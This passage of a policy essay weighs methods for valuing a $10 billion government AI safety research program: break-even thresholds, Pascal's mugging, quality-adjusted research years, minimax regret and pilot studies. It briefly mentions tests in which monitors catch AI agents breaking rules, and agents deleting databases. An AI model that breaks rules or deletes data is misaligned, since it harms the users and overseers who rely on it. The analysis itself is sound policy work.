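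The return on the alternative, basic research, is also hard to measure. The US government spends nearly $150 billion a year on research and development, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Research Agenda* (2026) says estimates of the return differ wildly with the methods and data. If basic research might return $1.50 to $5 per dollar, the safety program would have to prevent between three and ten outages to match it.

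CSIS argues for public funding of AI research on the grounds that companies underinvest in work that benefits other people. But the same argument applies to basic research, so it doesn't help a government choose between the two.

### Tiny chances of vast losses

The threshold of 3 in a million is so low that people could claim almost any program meets it. Someone could propose spending $10 billion on teaching schoolchildren to be polite to chatbots, on the theory that future AI systems will learn from those conversations and treat people better. Nobody could prove that the program wouldn't lower the chance of extinction by 3 in a million. The federal government spends about $7 trillion a year, so it could pay for only 700 programs of this size even if it funded nothing else.

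Counting future generations makes the problem worse. If an analyst adds 10 million billion future people and values each life at $10 million, the program breaks even when it lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 10 trillion. Philosophers call this reasoning Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which a stranger asks for a wallet and promises an enormous reward in return. However unlikely the stranger is to keep the promise, a large enough reward makes handing over the wallet look worthwhile.

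A critic could use the same reasoning to oppose the program with as little evidence as its supporters have. Safety research might slightly raise the chance of extinction, for instance by making powerful models reliable enough to sell sooner. An increase of 3 in a million would do $10 billion of harm.

It would be a mistake to dismiss every low threshold for this reason. How demanding the threshold is depends on the size of the risk, because the program can only remove a share of the risk that exists:

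| Chance that all Americans die without the program | Share the program must remove |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.03% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 29% |
| 1 in a million | Can't break even |

With the threshold written this way, supporters have to defend both a claim about the danger and a claim about the program. Supporters of a program that improves the monitoring of AI agents could at least point to tests in which monitors catch agents breaking rules, but supporters of politeness lessons would have no similar evidence. A government can also leave extinction out and check whether the program would still pay for itself by preventing outages. If it would, the tiny probabilities hardly matter. Otherwise, the government should ask for much better evidence before spending $10 billion, because the whole case depends on those probabilities.

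### Counting research years

Another approach is to estimate how much research safety funding produces, without putting a value on disasters. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a US nonprofit, commissioned models that measure this research in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs). One QARY is a year of full-time work by a research scientist of average ability, at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making AI models hard to fool with deliberately misleading inputs).

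Other work counts for more or less than this standard. Suppose a student's hour is worth a third of a scientist's, and the student spends three years on a topic twice as relevant. That gives 3 × ⅓ × 2 = 2 QARYs, before deductions for work done later and for the chance that the student leaves the field. A program's benefit is the QARYs expected with it minus those expected without it.

| Program | Cost | QARYs gained | QARYs per $1 million |
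|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas, a fellowship for young people | $9 million | 43 | 4.7 |
| Student group | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Workshop at NeurIPS, a large AI conference | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Social event at NeurIPS | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |

By these figures, the social event was about 6,000 times as cost-effective as the fellowship and produced a year of research for about $35. This is hard to believe because it requires a cheap party to have changed what many researchers worked on afterwards, which is difficult to check. CAIS also chose the inputs to reflect its own views, and it cautions against taking the numbers out of context.

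The rates can't be scaled up to $10 billion either. The program would buy 47,000 QARYs at the fellowship's rate and 290 million at the social event's rate, and the second figure is more than all the world's researchers could supply in a decade. A few cheap events may well be excellent value, but the number of conferences is limited, as is the number of attendees who might switch to safety research.

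Rankings also depend on when the research is done. CAIS assumes that research loses 20% of its value with each year's delay, since early work has more influence on a young field. One year of research today is then worth six years of research eight years from now, which lowers the estimated value of programs for students. Someone who thinks research becomes 20% more valuable each year, because it will be done on more advanced models, would value a year of research today at less than a quarter of a year of research eight years from now. Changing this assumption alone can reverse the order of student and professional programs.

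The measure is most useful for comparing similar programs, such as two workshops for the same kind of researcher. It doesn't count work by politicians or lobbyists, so it can't compare a workshop with a campaign for a new law. It also can't show whether a program is worth its cost. If $10 billion buys 47,000 QARYs, the program breaks even if those QARYs prevent two large outages costing $5 billion each, and nobody knows whether they would.

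### The smallest worst-case regret

Decision theorists have a rule, called minimax regret, for people who can't assign probabilities at all. An option's regret in a possible situation is how much worse its result is than the best result available there. The rule is to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest.

This example applies the rule to the $10 billion program, using invented numbers. If the research works, the program prevents $50 billion of harm, a net gain of $40 billion, while a smaller $2 billion program prevents $15 billion, a net gain of $13 billion. If the research fails, the government loses whatever it spent. All sums in the table are in billions of dollars.

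| Option | Net benefit if research fails | Net benefit if research works | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend nothing | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Small program | −2 | 13 | 27 |
| Full program | −10 | 40 | 10 |

The rule favors the full program, because wasting $10 billion is a smaller mistake than missing a gain of $40 billion. But when the only options are the full program and nothing, the rule gives the same answer as assuming a 50% chance that the research works. A government that thought the chance was 10% would expect to lose $5 billion on the full program, but the rule would still favor it.

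Adding another option can also change how the existing options rank. Suppose the government could instead spend the $10 billion on basic research, for a net gain of $20 billion whether or not the safety research works.

| Option | Regret if safety research fails | Regret if it works | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend nothing | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| Small program | 22 | 27 | 27 |
| Full program | 30 | 0 | 30 |
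| Basic research | 0 | 20 | 20 |

Basic research is now the best choice, and the small safety program ranks above the full one, although neither program has changed. An official who wanted a smaller program could raise its rank by adding basic research to the list.

Vast losses are an even bigger problem here than in a break-even analysis. If one column of the table represents a world in which the program saves all 340 million Americans, refusing to fund it has a regret of $3,400 trillion. The rule doesn't include the probability of that world, so following it means funding almost any program that someone can imagine preventing extinction.

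A more modest version of the idea is easier to defend. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* describes looking for "no regret" investments, which would benefit society whether or not a new risk appears. Backups that keep hospitals running are a plausible example, since they help after an AI failure and after an ordinary faulty update. The name overstates the case a little, because an investment can pay off in every situation and still be worse than an alternative. In the table above, basic research pays off in every situation, but its regret is $20 billion if the safety research works.

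### Small steps that buy information

A government could spend the first $1 billion of the $10 billion on a pilot and decide about the other $9 billion when it sees the results. Economists define the value of information as the improvement in the expected outcome from knowing those results before deciding.

Suppose again that the full program prevents $50 billion of harm if the research works and nothing if it fails, and that the pilot reliably shows which is the case. If *p* is the chance that the research works, the expected net benefits in billions of dollars are:

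- all at once: 50*p* − 10
- pilot first: (50 − 9)*p* − 1

| Chance that the research works | All at once | Pilot first |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | −9.0 | −0.2 |
| 10% | −5.0 | 3.1 |
| 20% | 0 | 7.2 |
| 30% | 5.0 | 11.3 |
| 90% | 35.0 | 35.9 |

The pilot is most valuable at 20%, where the full program just breaks even and the government is least sure what to do. At 90% it adds little, because the government would almost certainly go ahead anyway. At 2%, even the pilot isn't worth its cost.

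Information has no value if it wouldn't change the decision. Gan found something close to this in the simplest plans he tested, in which a company divides its computing power in fixed proportions. Choosing such a plan before anyone knows how well safety research works is only slightly worse than choosing it with that knowledge, unless safety work also advances capability.

A pilot can also give the wrong result. If the chance of success is 30% and the pilot catches all research that fails, running it first is still better than starting everything at once as long as the chance of it wrongly rejecting research that works is below about 50%. If the pilot catches only half of the failures, that limit falls to about 25%. If waiting for the results halved the $50 billion benefit, the pilot-first plan would be worth $3.8 billion, less than the $5 billion from starting everything at once.

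Some information is much cheaper than a pilot. In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) proposes that the US government extend the insurers' yearly terrorism exercise to the most severe AI risks. The existing scenarios include a cyberattack that takes down several cloud platforms at once, affecting hospital records, payments and transport. If 100 insurers each spent $50,000 of staff time on an AI version, the total would be $5 million, a two-thousandth of the research program's cost. Their answers could replace the CrowdStrike figure with an estimate for failures that AI might cause, although insurers have little experience of those failures either.

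How much the government can learn from a small step depends on the danger. A pilot could show within a year or two whether new monitoring methods stop AI agents from deleting databases, because such failures are common enough to count. No pilot could detect a reduction of 3 in a million in the chance of extinction, so the government would need indirect evidence, such as whether the methods still work on models more capable than the ones researchers developed them on.

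The savings also depend on the government's willingness to stop. In the example with a 30% chance of success, the pilot-first plan is better by $6.3 billion, all of which comes from not spending the other $9 billion when the research fails. By then the pilot will have staff, contractors and supporters in Congress. The government can make stopping easier by announcing in advance which test results would end the program, and by having outsiders run the tests.
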